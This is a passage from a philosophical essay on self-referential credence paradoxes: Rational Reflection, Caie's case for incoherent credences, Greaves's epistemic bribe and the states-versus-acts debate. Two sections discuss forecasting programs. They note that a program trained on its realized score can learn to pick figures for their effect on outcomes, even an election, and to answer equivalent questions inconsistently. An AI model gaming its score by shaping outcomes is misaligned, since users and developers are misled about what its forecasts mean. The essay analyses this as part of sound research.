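A reasoner might hope to do better by deferring to whatever credence is rational instead of to its own later credences. Rational Reflection is the principle that, on the supposition that the rational credence in a claim is r, the rational credence in it is r. Schechter (2024), in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction from a small part of it. Write Cr for the ideally rational credence. For any claim A, the weak principle is

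$$Cr(A \text{ and } Cr(A) = 0) = 0.$$

The weak principle rules out the odd thought "It may be raining and also be irrational to give rain any credence at all". The principle follows from the threshold form and, if there are only countably many candidates for the rational credences, from New Reflection. A well-known objection to full Rational Reflection is that learning what the rational credence was can itself be evidence that changes it. The weak principle avoids this objection because conditioning on new evidence never raises a credence from 0.

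Let L be a sentence provably equivalent to "The rational credence in L is 0".

1. By the weak principle, the rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0.
2. The second half of that conjunction is equivalent to L, so the rational credence in "L and L" is 0, and so is the rational credence in L.
3. But L is equivalent to the claim that its rational credence is 0, so we have proved L.
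4. A claim that we have proved has a rational credence above 0, which contradicts step 2.

Unlike the proof about A and B, this one doesn't divide into cases. The only logic it needs is a few simple facts about "and" and about equivalent claims. Step 4 looks the most vulnerable, because the proof of L relies on the weak principle. Schechter replies that people who accept such principles usually regard them as something like conceptual truths, so they should be willing to use them in proofs. For a closely related version of the argument, Schechter also shows that the relevant instance of the principle only needs a rational credence above 0. L follows from that instance, so L must then have a rational credence above 0 too.

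Every response to the contradiction has a drawback. If we accept it, a variant of the argument gives every claim a rational credence of 1. We could deny that L has a rational credence, but L seems perfectly meaningful. If we divide rational credence into levels, as Tarski did with truth, provably equivalent claims can have different rational credences. Denying that "L and L" is equivalent to L seems desperate. Schechter suggests that rejecting the weak principle may be the best option, but thinks this would mean giving up the search for any acceptable principle of this kind.

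### Failures without self-reference

According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), most philosophers find Reflection implausible because of more ordinary counterexamples, such as the drug that makes people think they can fly and the forgotten spaghetti dinner. Briggs collects several others, including one from Frank Arntzenius in which monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of mountains. You are now on the mountain path, so you should be certain of your route. When you arrive, your credence that you came this way will be only 0.5, because you would have the same memories in either case.

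In another example, from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. Persi is so eloquent that you will become certain of whatever he tells you. If he guesses when he doesn't know, your credence in heads, given that he will convince you of heads, should be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but Reflection requires it to be 1.

In these cases one credence is correct, and a later self with a better memory or a more critical attitude would have it. *Diachronic Dutch Books* attributes the typical counterexamples to a suspicion that one will not update by conditioning. A program with reliable records and well-tested code could reasonably set that suspicion aside for claims about rain.

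The noon sentence N is true if and only if the program's noon credence in N is below 1/2. Suppose the program is coherent and knows its present credence in N given each possible piece of evidence. It then can't be certain that it will condition on whatever evidence arrives before noon. To see why, suppose it is certain, and let x be its present credence in N given one possible piece of evidence, B. Given B, the program is certain that its noon credence in N will be x. If x is below 1/2, it must be certain of N given B, so x = 1. If x is at least 1/2, it must be certain that N is false given B, so x = 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the program must doubt that it will condition, however good its memory and code are. Briggs's derivation of Reflection remains valid, but its assumptions can't all hold when N is among the claims.

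Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument that also applies to the noon sentence. In the example with 0.4 and 0.6, a bookmaker offers the program an even bet today. The program wins 30 cents if the noon figure is 0.4 and loses 30 cents if it is 0.6. If the figure is 0.4, the bookmaker then pays the program 40 cents for a ticket that obliges it to pay $1 if N is true. N is true in that case, so the program loses 60 cents on the ticket and 30 cents overall. If the figure is 0.6, the program loses 30 cents on the first bet. It therefore loses 30 cents either way, even though it considers each bet fair when it accepts it.

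But similar bets exploit someone who merely suspects that a drug will distort their judgment, which is hardly irrational. Briggs concludes that the losses reveal self-doubt, not incoherence. *Diachronic Dutch Books* criticizes the test Briggs uses to separate the two, because it would count some people who only doubt themselves as incoherent if they will know their own later credences. Even so, the program's attitude today seems to be self-doubt, since its present credences obey the axioms and it is right to distrust the noon figure.

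Rational Reflection may have ordinary counterexamples too. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, imagines a student, Modini, who is 95% confident of one answer to a disputed philosophical question. She drops to 75% when she learns how many experts disagree. More experienced students then persuade her that rational people trust their own judgment and ignore evidence that they might be mistaken. This theory is false, but she has good reason to believe it, and it implies that her rational credence is 95%. She stays at 75%, and Christensen argues that this can be rational.

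One defense of Modini is that she expects a credence of 0.75 to be more accurate than one of 0.95. This is true by the Brier score, which gives expected penalties of about 0.19 for 0.75 and 0.23 for 0.95. Christensen thinks this defense doesn't work in general. Another student, Armod, might have good reason to believe that inaccuracy is the plain distance from the truth, without squaring. His expected penalty is then 0.375 for 0.75 and only 0.275 for 0.95, but he too can rationally stay at 0.75. Similarly, someone who measures inaccuracy by plain distance can rationally have a credence of 1/6 that a fair die will land on two, although a credence of 0 has a lower expected penalty.

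On Christensen's view, people who get evidence that their credence is irrational should change it only if the evidence also points to a more ordinary defect, such as having done a calculation while short of oxygen. This makes Schechter's weak principle easier to reject. Christensen's examples don't involve a rational credence of 0, but the reasoning seems to apply there too. A student could accept a false theory on which the rational credence in some claim is 0, and still give the claim 0.1 out of modesty. However, Christensen acknowledges that people can rationally hold a credence they believe to be irrational only if they are wrong about what rationality requires. The argument therefore doesn't justify violating the weak principle when a reasoner has the correct theory of rationality, and that reasoner still faces the paradox about L.

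## The view that rational credences can be incoherent

The arguments against introspection and self-trust all assume coherence. The philosopher Michael Caie questioned that assumption in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013). According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper challenges the claim that coherent credences best serve the goal of representing the world accurately. Caie's main example is π, a sentence equivalent to "The credence in this sentence is not at least 1/2". Some incoherent credences in π and its negation are more accurate than any coherent ones.

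### Scoring a credence in the world it brings about

The accuracy argument for coherence compares the accuracy of credences in every possible world. But a reasoner with credence 0.3 in π can only be in a world where π is true, so how accurate that credence would be if π were false seems irrelevant. Caie therefore treats adopting credences as an act and scores them only in the world that would result from holding them.

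Let x be the credence in π and y the credence in not-π.

- If x is below 1/2, π is true and the Brier score is ((1 − x)² + y²)/2. This is always more than 0.125.
- If x is at least 1/2, π is false and the score is (x² + (1 − y)²)/2. The lowest value is 0.125, at x = 1/2 and y = 1.

The best credences are 1/2 in π and 1 in not-π, which sum to 1.5. If a coherent reasoner has credence x in π, its credence in not-π is 1 − x. Its score is then (1 − x)² if π is true and x² if π is false. This score is never below 0.25.

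| Credences in π and not-π | Resulting truth value of π | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | true | 1 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | true | 0.5625 |
| 0.49 and 0 | true | 0.130 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | false | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 1 | false | 0.125 |

With credences of 0.5 in π and 1 in not-π, the reasoner is certain of not-π, which is true. The only penalty comes from the credence in π, which cannot go below 0.5 without making π true. To be coherent, the reasoner would have to lower its credence in not-π to 0.5, which would add an equally large error. Credences of 0.49 in π and 0 in not-π do almost as well, because the only error is again in the credence in π, although they sum to less than 1.

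Following the usual argument for coherence would make the reasoner less accurate here. By that argument, the reasoner should move from 0.5 and 1 to the nearest coherent pair, 0.25 and 0.75, because that pair has a lower Brier score whether π is true (0.5625 against 0.625) or false (0.0625 against 0.125). But the move makes π true, so the reasoner's actual score rises from 0.125 to 0.5625. A student makes a similar mistake if she decides not to study because, whether she passes or fails, she would rather have had the evening off.

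Caie's rule changes nothing for claims about the weather. It is also compatible with coherent credences about the self-supporting handstand, because certainty of success and certainty of failure both get a perfect score. It requires incoherence only when certainty either way would be mistaken.

### Introspection and calibration

Caie also argues from introspection, as Campbell-Moore notes. A coherent reasoner cannot be certain whether its credence in π is at least 1/2. If it can be rational to know one's own credences in such a case, it can be rational to be incoherent. Caie's accuracy rule selects credence 1/2 in π and 1 in not-π, which fits this argument well. A reasoner with these credences is certain of not-π, which is equivalent to the true claim that its credence in π is at least 1/2.

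The conflict between coherence and introspection doesn't show which of them to give up, and it may be possible to give up something else instead. In *Paradox and Belief*, Caie (2011) argued that people who respond to the ordinary liar paradox by giving up parts of classical logic should do the same for claims about what a reasoner believes. They could then keep all the plausible principles about rational credence. Bowen starts from the same conflict and concludes that a reasoner should suspend judgment about the probabilistic liar.

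Caie's rule requires a program to have incoherent credences even when it has the computing power to avoid them. The program could make its credences in π and not-π sum to 1 with a single subtraction, but the rule forbids this. So the fact that no program can recognize every logical truth is not a reason to consider this loss of coherence small.

In *Calibration and Probabilism* (2014), Caie turned to a different argument for coherence, from van Fraassen's *Calibration* (1983). Mahtani explains this argument with a pack of cards in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*. Suppose you have credence 1/4 that a particular face-down card is a diamond. In a set containing only that claim, the frequency of truths is either 0 or 1, so your credence can't match it. But if you had the same credence about each of the 52 cards, you would be perfectly calibrated, so your credence in the original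 claim is "calibratable". Van Fraassen holds that credences are irrational if one can work out in advance that anyone who had them would not be calibratable, and he derives the axioms of probability from this principle.

Caie applies van Fraassen's principle to Annie, who has a credence in a sentence she is certain is equivalent to "Annie's credence in this sentence is not at least 0.5". To make her calibratable, we would have to add similar claims in which she has the same credence, each true exactly if her credence in it is not at least 0.5. If that credence is 0.3, all the added claims are true, and if it is 0.7, they are all false. However many claims we add, the frequency of true ones is either 100% or 0% and never matches her credence. The principle therefore makes Annie irrational whatever her credence in the sentence is. Mahtani reports that the same happens if Annie is not certain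 of the equivalence but gives it some credence above 0.

Caie objects that rationality can't require the impossible. In a reply to Mahtani, Caie suggests that defenders of the frequency approach should instead tell Annie to get as close to the frequencies as she can, even if this sometimes makes her incoherent. If we measure closeness by squared distance, the best credences in her sentence and its negation are again 1/2 and 1.

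Mahtani thinks a small change might save van Fraassen's principle. We could ask whether the credences could be calibrated, without requiring that Annie hold them in that case. Some claims are consistent even though a particular person cannot believe them without being wrong, such as the claim that this person has no beliefs. Mahtani thinks the rationality of a person's beliefs should depend only on whether their contents are consistent.

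Caie answers that calibration matters only if it is something to aim for, and in that case what counts is how well calibrated Annie's credences would be if she had them. Caie compares this to Moore's paradox, the oddity of believing "It is raining and I don't believe that it is". This could be true, and other people could correctly believe it about me, but it would be irrational for me to believe it. Caie suggests that this is because it would be false if I believed it. The same reasoning would also support scoring the accuracy of credences only in the world they bring about.

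This supports Caie less than it appears to. If I believe the sentence and know what I believe, I must think both that I believe it is raining and that I don't. That inconsistency explains why my beliefs are irrational, so the explanation doesn't need to appeal to accuracy as a goal.

### What else the rule requires

Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015 and developed the reply in *Self-Referential Probability*. Campbell-Moore accepts the calculation for π but applies the same rule to other sentences, where the results are harder to believe.

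One such sentence is equivalent to "My credence in this sentence is above −1/4 and below 1/2". If we don't assume that credences lie between 0 and 1, the best credence in it is −1/4, which makes the sentence false and gives a squared error of 0.0625. The best credence between 0 and 1 is 1/2, with an error of 0.25. Ordinary accuracy arguments explain why we should rule out negative credences, since a credence of −1/4 is farther from both possible truth values than a credence of 0 is. We lose that explanation under Caie's rule, though we can still rule out negative credences by definition.

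The rule can also require different credences in sentences that are obviously equivalent. Take π and the longer sentence "π, and either it is raining or it isn't". The best credences are 1/2 in π, which makes both sentences false, and 0 in the longer one. Their average score is 0.125, whereas equal credences can do no better than 0.25. Campbell-Moore credits this example to Benja Fallenstein. It seems worse than the original incoherence because the two sentences describe the same possibility, so the reasoner no longer has a single credence in it.

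Introspection can also fail, although it was supposed to support Caie's view. Suppose δ is equivalent to "My credence in δ is at most 1/2". The best credence in δ is exactly 1/2, which makes δ true. An introspective reasoner with that credence would be certain that its credence in δ is at most 1/2, but that claim is equivalent to δ, in which its credence is only 1/2. This example assumes that the reasoner has equal credence in the two equivalent claims. If the claims count as separate sentences, then under Caie's rule the best credences would be 1/2 in δ and 1 in the claim about the reasoner's credence. That preserves introspection, but only by again giving equivalent sentences different credences.

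Another problem is that the verdict depends on how we measure accuracy. Let δ now be equivalent to "My credence in δ is at most 0.5, or else it is at most 0.6 and my credence in not-δ is at least 0.2". Two pairs of credences in δ and not-δ are candidates for the best score, and both make δ true. The table also includes the logarithmic score, which penalizes a credence of x by −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false.

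| Credences in δ and not-δ | Average absolute distance | Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.347 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.367 |

Absolute distance favors 0.5 and 0, while the Brier score favors 0.6 and 0.2. (The thesis prints the first pair in reverse order, which doesn't fit the arithmetic.) We could dismiss absolute distance because it isn't strictly proper, but the logarithmic score is strictly proper and also favors different credences from the Brier score. These differences don't matter in the usual accuracy argument, because every continuous, strictly proper score leads to the same requirement of coherence.

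A defender of Caie's rule could argue that one measure is correct, let each reasoner have its own, or allow any credences that are best by some reasonable measure. Campbell-Moore also considers the view that one measure is correct but we don't know which. In that case, a reasoner couldn't tell whether its own credences were rational.

These examples follow a general pattern. Take any credences in a sentence and its negation that would have a Brier score below 0.25 if the sentence were true. For example, credences of 0.9 in the sentence and 0.3 in its negation would score 0.05. Campbell-Moore shows how to build a sentence for which Caie's rule requires exactly these credences, as long as the language can describe the necessary conditions. The sentence is true if the reasoner has these credences, or any others that would score worse than 0.05 if it were true, and false otherwise. Any credences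 that would score better than 0.05 if the sentence were true therefore make it false, so they actually score far worse. Because the required credences vary from sentence to sentence, Caie's rule can't replace coherence with a weaker general law relating the credences in a sentence and its negation.

I don't think this refutes the rule, because we might expect sentences designed to reward strange credences to require them. Caie makes a similar point in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism* about the broader view that one should adopt the credences one expects to have the best results for accuracy. If the view has reasonable implications in enough central cases, it is hard to say whether the odd cases are counterexamples or surprising discoveries. The same question arises for consequentialism in ethics, the view that acts should be judged by their results.

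But that paper also raises a different problem. To work out the expected accuracy of adopting some credences, a reasoner needs credences about what would happen if it adopted them. Caie argues that reasoners often lack these because they can't consider all the ways accuracy might depend on their choice. A simple weather program, for example, may have credences about rain but no way to represent the effects of its own forecasts. In such cases the view implies that all credences are permissible, that none are, or that they can't be assessed. This seems more damaging than the strange sentences, since it would affect ordinary beliefs.

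### Betting on π

If you bet at your credences, you will lose money on π whatever your credence in it is. With credence 0.6, you would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if π is true, but π would be false, so you would lose the 60 cents. With credence 0.3, you would sell the same ticket for 30 cents, but π would be true, so you would pay out $1 and lose 70 cents. The smallest possible loss is 50 cents, at a credence of 1/2. A bookmaker who knows your credence can exploit you with a single bet, even if your credences are coherent. Campbell-Moore proves that the same is true of every sentence that would be false if you were certain of it and true if you were certain of its negation.

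Caie suggests that a reasoner facing a guaranteed loss should make it as small as possible. Whether this favors incoherence depends on which bets we count. With credences of 1/2 in π and 1 in not-π, you could lose 50 cents on a $1 bet on π and nothing on a $1 bet on not-π, an average of 25 cents. With 1/2 in each, you could lose 50 cents on either bet, so the average is 50 cents. But a bookmaker who sells you both bets together takes 50 cents from you in the incoherent case ($1.50 for a guaranteed $1) and nothing in the coherent case. If we include this combined bet, both pairs of credences average about 33 cents. They also tie if we compare only the largest loss on either bet alone.

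Campbell-Moore shows that minimizing the average loss on single tickets is the same as applying Caie's accuracy rule with absolute distance as the measure. So in the example that compares 0.5 and 0 with 0.6 and 0.2, a reasoner that minimizes this loss can't also minimize its Brier score.

Campbell-Moore concludes that you shouldn't bet at your credence in π. If your credence in π is 0.3 and you know this, you can work out that π is true. You should then be willing to pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if π is true. In general, the fair price for a sentence like π is its truth value given your actual credence, while the fair price for claims that don't depend on your credences is still your credence. You shouldn't raise your credence in π to match the price, because a credence of 1 would make π false and reduce the fair price to 0.

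This is odd if we think of a credence of 0.3 as a willingness to pay 30 cents for a $1 ticket. Campbell-Moore rejects that definition, and the forecasting program shows how a credence can differ from the price one would pay. Once the program has published a credence of 0.5 in the noon sentence, it can use that fact to bet with complete confidence that the sentence is false. But the same problem arises for a sentence about prices, such as "My fair price for a $1 ticket on this sentence is below 50 cents". Separating prices from credences does not provide a fair price for that ticket.

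### A program trained on its realized score

Suppose a developer trains the forecasting program to minimize its Brier score on actual outcomes and asks it about both the noon sentence and its negation. On Caie's view, the program should publish 0.5 for the noon sentence and 1 for the negation. If its figures vary slightly from run to run, it should aim slightly above 0.5 for the noon sentence. Publishing 0.52 and 1 gives a score of 0.135, but publishing 0.49 and 1 makes the noon sentence true and raises the score to 0.63.

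The program could score even better if users asked the same question in many different wordings. Suppose there are 100 equivalent sentences, including the noon sentence, and their truth depends only on the figure for the noon sentence. The program could publish 0.5 for the noon sentence and 0 for the other 99, with an average score of 0.0025. Ninety-nine of its figures would be exactly right, but a user who noticed that the sentences were equivalent would reasonably find the answers baffling.

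Training would not necessarily lead to these figures. A program that learns by trial and error could discover them, because it compares the scores that different figures receive. But many training methods take the correct answer as given and move the program's figure toward it. Such training would raise a figure of 0.49, which makes the noon sentence true, and lower a figure of 0.51, which makes it false, so the figure would hover around 1/2. The negation would then be true about half the time, so its figure would settle near 1/2 too. The program would end up roughly coherent, with a score of about 0.25.

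The developer could also enforce coherence by having the program calculate its figure for the negation as 1 minus its figure for the noon sentence. Its best score would again be 0.25. Trial-and-error training on separate figures gives a better score because it lets the program choose figures for their effect on what is true. The Brier score would reward this just as much if the figures affected an election.

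## The view that accuracy judges a belief, not the effects of adopting it

Under Caie's rule, a reasoner can score better by changing the facts to suit its credences. With π this can seem harmless, since the only fact that changes is whether π is true. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves described cases where credences also affect other facts. In the most troublesome case, a reasoner scores best by denying something it can plainly see.

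### A bribe paid in accuracy

Emily sees a child on the grass in front of her in a garden. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x. So each has a 50% chance of coming out if she is certain that the child is there, and all ten will come out if she is certain that no child is there.

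Emily needs credences in eleven claims, one about the child she sees and one about each of the others. Her best credence in each of the ten is simply its chance. Adding up the squared errors instead of averaging them gives these totals:

- If she is certain of the child she sees, she makes no error about that child and an error of 0.25 about each of the others, for a total of 2.5.
- If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, she makes an error of 1 about that child and none about the others, for a total of 1.

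Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, calculate the expected total for every x:

$$(1-x)^2 + 10 \cdot \frac{x}{2}\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right) = 1 + 3x - \frac{3x^2}{2}.$$

The total rises from x = 0 to x = 1, so believing her eyes is the worst thing Emily can do for her overall accuracy. This result depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. With three, believing her eyes would give the lowest expected total. With four, every x would give a total of 1, and with five or more, denying what she sees gives the lowest total. The result also depends on how we measure accuracy, but Konek and Levinstein note that a similar case exists for any measure.

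Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe". The ten other claims have no bearing on whether a child is standing on the grass, so Emily gains only by being right about other things. A detective, by contrast, might reasonably give up a firm belief about the time of a murder because it conflicts with ten well-supported claims about the suspects' movements, which are evidence about the time. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, compares trades like Emily's to those in ethics. Theories that derive what we should do from what is good often approve implausible trade-offs between actions, and Berker argues that the same happens with beliefs.

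Greaves thinks that any plausible accuracy-based theory implies that Emily should take the bribe. A reasonable measure combines the accuracy of all her credences, so reducing her errors about many other claims can outweigh a large error about one. If Greaves is right, accuracy can't be what makes credences rational, and the accuracy argument for coherence loses its basis.

### States and acts

According to Konek and Levinstein, the bribe looks attractive only if we confuse which credences are most accurate, given the facts as they stand, with which are best to adopt. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe, so that all ten children are about to come out. The most accurate credences are now 1 in all eleven claims. But adopting them would raise her expected total error from 1 to 5, because each of the ten children would then have only a 50% chance of coming out.

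Konek and Levinstein explain this view with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Actions are supposed to make the world fit our desires, whereas beliefs are supposed to fit the world. Suppose God believes that there is light when there is none, and this belief causes light to appear. The belief becomes accurate, but on this view it gets no extra credit as a belief for having caused the light.

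The two questions lead to two formulas. Let c be the reasoner's present credences, and let I(q, w) be the inaccuracy of credences q in world w. The expected inaccuracy of the act of adopting q is

$$\sum_w c(w \parallel q)\, I(q,w),$$

where c(w ∥ q) is the reasoner's credence that w would be the actual world if it adopted q. The expected inaccuracy of q as a state is

$$\sum_w c(w)\, I(q,w).$$

The second formula uses the same weights whichever credences we assess, just as the Brier score calculation for rain kept p fixed while the stated number varied.

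The second formula doesn't rule out the bribe by itself. Under a strictly proper score, a reasoner with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others. After taking the bribe, Emily gives no weight to worlds with a child in front of her, so she expects her credence of 0 to be perfectly accurate. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle called Deference to Chance. If a reasoner is certain what the chances are given its evidence, but its credences don't match them, it should use the chances to estimate inaccuracy. Emily's evidence makes the chance of a child in front of her 1, so she ought to prefer a credence of 1 to her own.

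The argument depends heavily on this principle, because it lets Emily's evidence overrule her credences. Konek and Levinstein acknowledge that the principle isn't fully general. It would give the wrong answer in a version of the garden where the children reward mistaken credences about the chances themselves.

They also argue that assessing the act of adopting a credence is a practical matter, even for someone who cares only about accuracy. Building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary can make people's beliefs more accurate, but you aren't epistemically irrational if you don't read the diary.

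### Credences that endorse themselves

On Konek and Levinstein's account, a reasoner is epistemically irrational if it prefers other credences to its own, or ought to prefer them given its evidence. Suppose it knows its own credence in a claim and the claim's response function, which gives the claim's chance at each credence the reasoner might have. Then only a fixed point, a credence equal to the chance it produces, is rational, because at any other credence the reasoner ought to prefer one that matches the chance.

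| Case | Chance of the claim at credence x | Most accurate credence to adopt | Credences that endorse themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child Emily sees | 1 | 0, because of the other ten claims | 1 |
| Bob's leap | x | 0 or 1 | all |
| Alice's promotion, gradual version | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The noon sentence | 1 if x is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | none |

Bob, another of Greaves's characters, is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. If he adopts credence x, his expected penalty is x(1 − x), which is zero only if he is certain of success or of failure, even though any credence he adopts will match the chance.

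Carr, whose handstand example has the same structure, gives three reasons for allowing intermediate credences. First, your evidence supports success and failure equally. Second, you might have good evidence that you tend to stay unsure in such situations. Third, it would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

In Greaves's original promotion example, Alice's chance of promotion falls gradually from 1 to 0 as her credence that she will get it rises. Both assessments favor 0.5, but in different ways. If her credence is 0.3, she knows that her chance is 0.7, so she ought to prefer a credence of 0.7, not 0.5. If she moved to 0.7, she ought to prefer 0.3 again. At 0.5 she would have no reason to move, but she would have no reason to move to 0.5 from any other credence.

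A credence can also endorse itself without much evidence for it. Carr imagines a claim whose chance will differ by 0.5 from whatever credence you adopt, unless you adopt 0.79, in which case the chance will be 0.79. This doesn't mean the evidence supports the claim to degree 0.79. Carr uses the example against a proposal to score credences by their distance from the chances, but it seems to count against Konek and Levinstein's account too, because 0.79 is the only credence their account allows.

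For the noon sentence, no credence endorses itself. Konek and Levinstein discuss a version of Alice's promotion with the same sharp threshold and conclude that she is irrational whatever her credence is. They accept this result and compare it to a practical dilemma in which Betsy must choose between two buttons that detect her preferences. The button she prefers will pay $50 and the other will pay $100. If she has no preference, button A will pay $10 and button B nothing. Whatever her attitude, she ought to have a different one. Konek and Levinstein blame this on the cruelty of the world, not on their theory of rationality.

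Pettigrew's *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2018) rejects such dilemmas. For Pettigrew, being rational means doing as well as you can in your situation, even if all your options are flawed. Joyce, by Pettigrew's account, accepts that every option can be irrational, as when someone will receive whatever whole number of dollars they name and could always have named a larger one. If we apply Pettigrew's view to the noon sentence, at least one credence must be permissible. The obvious candidate is 0.5, which is as close to the truth as the noon figure can get. But choosing it for that reason means assessing credences by the facts they bring about, which the distinction between states and acts was supposed to avoid.

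### What becomes of the aim of accuracy

Carr agrees that rational belief should match the world rather than change it, but thinks that this undermines the usual explanation of why we should be coherent, which is that rational believers aim at the truth and coherent credences serve that aim. In the handstand example, suppose your credence in success is 0.5. You know that if you were certain of success, you would be perfectly accurate. But the formula for states gives certainty of success an expected penalty of 0.5, because it gives half the weight to worlds where you fail, even though you wouldn't fail if you were certain. Carr concludes that this number measures how well a mathematical function fits various worlds, whether or not anyone there has the credences it describes, and so can't be the expected inaccuracy of anyone's beliefs.

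In *A modesty proposal*, Carr (2019) argues that the accuracy arguments for coherence, conditioning and the Principal Principle work only if we ignore the consequences of adopting credences. Carr would keep coherence and conditioning but give up the claim that they are justified as ways of pursuing accuracy.

Konek and Levinstein respond with an analogy. Giving your partner socks for their birthday, along with a pill that makes them want socks, guarantees that the gift matches their desires. Paying attention to what they want and buying that is less reliable, but it produces a match in the right way. Likewise, they argue, coherence is a good way to become accurate by fitting your credences to the world. The analogy is persuasive for gifts, but it seems to concede Carr's main point, because if accuracy counts only when it comes about in the right way, something other than accuracy has to explain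 which way is right.

Joyce also distinguishes acts from states. Carr describes a 2013 reply to Caie in which Joyce appeals to Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that is sure to contain some money. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, since your choice can't change what is already there. But if someone offers you a pill before the prediction that will make you take only the closed box, they recommend swallowing it, even though they disapprove of the choice it leads to. Similarly, Joyce could approve of adopting incoherent credences in a self-undermining claim while considering the resulting state irrational.

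Carr objects that this doesn't work for the handstand. Nothing is wrong with being certain of success, except that someone who started at 0.5 got there without conditioning. So we can't approve of the change and criticize only its result. Konek and Levinstein avoid this conflict because they allow every credence in such cases, but then their account doesn't explain why someone at 0.5 should stay there instead of jumping to 1.

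Joyce and Pettigrew also disagree about what kind of argument the accuracy argument for coherence is. Pettigrew treats credences as options, measures their value by accuracy, and applies principles of decision theory. Joyce relies on the evidential principle that if one set of credences is more accurate than another in every possible world, every consistent body of evidence supports the first set better. Joyce can more easily explain what is wrong with the bribe, because the children's offer doesn't weaken Emily's evidence that there is a child in front of her. Anyone who argues as Pettigrew does must explain which decision principle applies when the options affect the facts.

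Ignoring the effects of credences has a strange consequence for beliefs about one's own beliefs. In an example adapted from Carr, a program now considers it 50% likely that its noon credence in rain will be exactly 0.6. At noon, it could be correctly certain whether its credence in rain is 0.6 without learning anything about the weather. But judged by its present credences, certainty either way has an expected penalty of 0.5, while a credence of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25. The formula for states therefore favors being unsure of one's own credences, even though knowing them would always be more accurate. Carr finds this bizarre, but also points out that if rationality always required certainty about one's own credences, no evidence that introspection is unreliable could justify doubting them.

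### Three ways to score a credence in π

Konek and Levinstein apply their account both to cases where a credence causes a fact and to cases where it settles the fact by definition, as it does with π. A reasoner must take into account the evidence its credences provide about the facts, but it need not exploit this connection to become more accurate.

Campbell-Moore compares several ways to score credences in such sentences. Suppose a reasoner knows that its present credences are 1/3 in π and 2/3 in not-π. Since 1/3 is below 1/2, π is true. The table gives the Brier scores of three candidate pairs of credences, with the best score in each row in bold.

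| World used for scoring | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the candidate would bring about (Caie's rule) | 0.444 | **0.125** | 1 |
| Both, weighted by the present credences | **0.222** | 0.292 | 0.667 |
| The one the present credences make actual | 0.444 | 0.625 | **0** |

The second method, the ordinary expectation, endorses the present credences, as it would any other coherent pair. But it gives weight 2/3 to the world where π is false, even though the reasoner can infer from its own credence that π is true. The third method uses this information and recommends credences of 1 and 0. Campbell-Moore suggests this method for reasoners who know their own credences and compares it to Deference to Chance.

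If the reasoner follows the recommendation, its credence in π becomes 1, which makes π false. The third method then recommends a credence of 0 in π and 1 in its negation. Adopting those credences makes π true, so the recommendation returns to 1 and 0. Caie's pair of 1/2 and 1 isn't stable either, because it makes π false, and 0 and 1 are then perfectly accurate. No credence in π is stable, so a reasoner that keeps following the recommendations will revise its credences forever.

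The third method does help defend coherence. Each pair it recommends is coherent, and the usual accuracy argument works again because the truth value of π stays fixed while we compare credences. A reasoner that moves from Caie's pair to 1/4 and 3/4 makes π true and ends up less accurate, but on this view that loss doesn't count against the argument.

The defense is less satisfying here than it is for claims about rain. Pettigrew considers that if incoherent credences were irrational because other credences dominated them, but coherent credences were irrational for some other reason, it would be true but disingenuous to say that we had established coherence. On Konek and Levinstein's account, this is the situation with π.

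### Training without credit for effects

This view implies that developers should hold the outcomes fixed when comparing possible forecasts. Unlike trial and error, training that moves each forecast toward the recorded outcome does this, because it doesn't reward the program for influencing that outcome.

Suppose a program is in Emily's position and assigns a probability of 0 to there being a child in front of it. Training will raise this probability because the child is there, even though the denial made the program's predictions about the other ten children more accurate. As the probability approaches 1, the chance that each of the other children comes out falls to 50%, and the program's probabilities for them should settle around 0.5. Its total error rises from 1 to about 2.5.

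This kind of training doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If a program assigns a bank run a probability of 0.9 and the forecast causes one, the recorded outcome will still support a high probability. The training only removes the reward for choosing a forecast because of what it will cause.

For the noon sentence, such training keeps the figure near 1/2 only if each adjustment is small. A program that moved its figure all the way to the recorded outcome each time would alternate between 0 and 1 and be completely wrong every day. Konek and Levinstein acknowledge that their account identifies bad states but doesn't tell anyone exactly what to do. The program still has to publish a figure at noon, and on their account every figure is irrational.

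## Keeping coherence by giving up exact self-knowledge

Konek and Levinstein call every credence in π irrational because they assume the reasoner knows which credence it has. A reasoner that is unsure whether its credence in π is below 1/2 can't use that credence to work out whether π is true. So it might be able to stay coherent about π by knowing slightly less about itself.

A rival response tries to keep both coherence and self-knowledge by rejecting the equivalence that causes the trouble.

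### Refusing to believe that one is an anti-expert

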